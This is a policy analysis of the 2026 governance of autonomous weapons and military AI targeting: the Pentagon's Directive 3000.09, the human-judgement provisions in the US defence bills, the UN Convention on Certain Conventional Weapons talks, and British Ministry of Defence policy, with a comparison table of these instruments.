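On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum that required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. The memorandum sets no rule for individual strikes.

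The deadline passed on 3 September. No revised directive had been made public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine. It was still expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters for drones and robots to begin work by October 2027, and doesn't mention a change to the directive.

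Outsiders disagree about how much the directive should change. CSIS wants it to cover more software, while Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. The definitions will affect how many weapons need senior review, so a small change in wording could matter more than a new statement of principle.

### What Congress has considered

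In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its version of the annual defence bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer attribute the rules to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and substantial parts to another by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

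The text would turn the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". It is more specific than the directive about what this involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

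O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would stop the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement in the targeting sequence. That is probably right, but the involvement could be limited to supervision. A weapon that fires unless an operator stops it could satisfy these requirements. If the operator had only two seconds to stop it, the dispute would again be about what "appropriate" means. Still, if these requirements became law, the Pentagon could not lawfully drop them by revising its directive.

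The committee also wants a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and the House version of the bill includes a reporting programme for AI incidents. Both would flag problems only after they occur. The Senate text would have the Pentagon's testing office check that systems work under realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

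H.R. 9729, a separate House bill, comes closer to requiring an independent check. For five years, it would require a second source that was not generated exclusively by AI. It would thus regulate the evidence behind a target rather than merely add another person to approve it. The experiments and the shootdowns both suggest that this evidence is the right thing to regulate.

But a source that people produced isn't necessarily independent. Analysts created the outdated record on the Minab school by hand, before Maven had any role. If an old database entry can count as the second source, it could support a recommendation that came from the same entry. The word "exclusively" leaves another gap, because a report that software drafted and an analyst briefly edited might qualify. A stronger rule would require someone to get the second source separately and, for a building, recently enough to show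 its current use. Five years would be long enough to learn how much such a rule slows the military down, if the Pentagon kept records of the errors it caught.

None of this has legal force until Congress passes it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. The Senate committee approved its version of the defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the whole bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. An attempt to begin debate in the Senate failed on 14 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206.

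The bill was probably still not law at the start of December. The committee's version would authorise a separate command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. But the Pentagon memo that Vincent obtained, dated 30 November, still included plans in case Congress passed no legislation for the command. Negotiators from the two chambers could also remove or weaken the bill's provisions on human judgement before any defence act passes.

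### The talks at the United Nations

Most of the international negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 5 September 2026, a group of government experts finished three years of work with a non-binding text on weapons that can identify, select and engage targets by themselves. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes its statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts, and the final version does not mention ethics or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, notes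 that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

In the United Nations transcript, the chair explains that under one paragraph, whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended. On this point, the chair's reading is stricter than the American directive, which relies much more on intended use when deciding which weapons need a senior review. A weapon that can choose its own targets would count as autonomous on the chair's reading, even if its owner planned to use it only with approval.

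The chair treated groups of targets much as the Pentagon does. People may select a particular formation, but if they select only a category and the weapon finds the targets that fit it, the weapon counts as autonomous. Turkey recorded its understanding that "control" and "judgment" didn't mean constant direct human control at every stage. That fits the rest of the text, which doesn't require approval for every shot.

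The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise under which governments will spend two more years developing an instrument and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

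Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding agreement is still possible. Max Tegmark of the advocacy group Future of Life Institute complained in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had agreed "to just talk" for a fourteenth year. Both descriptions are fair, because the new mandate refers to an actual instrument, but any government that opposed binding rules in November can block them again in 2028.

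The ICRC wants a treaty that would settle more of the hard cases in advance. In a working paper for the September talks, ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farmhouse becomes a lawful target only if someone uses it for military purposes. That use can change within hours, and the restriction would leave people, rather than weapons, to judge it.

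A UN treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Maven-style software if people still chose the targets. A separate resolution on military AI is broader, but it only arranged informal discussions. The General Assembly adopted it in 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia among the five, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Like most of the Assembly's resolutions, it isn't legally binding.

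### British policy

Britain is bound by Article 57, so its forces, unlike American forces, have a treaty duty to verify targets. In a 2022 policy paper on military AI, the Ministry of Defence promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervision in real time, or limits that people set before the weapon is used, so the policy, like the American directive, doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

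The ministry also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. What that rules out depends on the meaning of "fully autonomous". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined because it worried, reasonably, that a definition might go out of date or accidentally cover existing defences. Without one, though, Parliament can't easily tell whether a new weapon breaks the promise. In 2024 the ministry added internal rules that make senior people responsible for the risks of the AI their organisations use. These are instructions to the armed forces and officials, and the ministry can change them without a vote in Parliament.

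### The Pentagon's defence and its critics

The instruments differ in how much they ask of a person and in whether anyone has to obey them.

| Instrument | Step it governs | What it demands | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | Planning until the weapon can no longer be stopped | Feasible verification, and cancellation if the target proves wrong | Yes, on parties, and probably on others through customary law |
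| Directive 3000.09 | Design, testing and use of weapons | Human judgement, and senior approval of some weapons | Inside the Pentagon |
| April 2026 doctrine | The targeting sequence | Oversight and a responsible commander | Authoritative, with exceptions |
| Senate committee text | Design, testing and use | Supervision, a way to stop the system, and records | Only if enacted |
| H.R. 9729 | Evidence for a target | A second source not generated exclusively by AI | Only if enacted |
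| UN experts' text | Use of autonomous weapons | Human control and judgement | No |
| British policy | Use of weapons that select targets | Supervision or limits set in advance | Inside the Ministry of Defence |

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said a planned network of AI agents would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of targeting.

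These statements may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't guarantee that practice. The directive allows autonomous weapons, and the new doctrine anticipates systems in which AI acts first. The official also promised human approval only for "critical" decisions and didn't explain which decisions are critical. Phalanx can already find, select and shoot at a target by itself, so the statement about AI is accurate only if the Pentagon doesn't count older systems like Phalanx as AI.

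The Pentagon's better argument, made in the doctrine, is the speed of future wars. This argument is convincing for missile defence, and the ICRC's proposals would still allow autonomous weapons to shoot down missiles. It is much less convincing for a strike on a building. After the Minab strike, the technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the speed of the targeting system had made a database error lethal.

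Anthropic, whose Claude model runs inside Maven, made a different objection. The company fell out with the Pentagon after insisting that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Better software could eventually resolve the concern about reliability, but it would not satisfy people who think a machine should never decide to kill a person, such as UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called such weapons "morally repugnant".

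The Pentagon also relies on the principle that commanders remain responsible, whatever tools they use. Responsibility can make people more careful before a strike, but only if they expect someone to find out what they checked. The Senate's proposed records would help by preserving the data and logic behind a target. They would be more useful if they also showed what the commander had read before approving the target.
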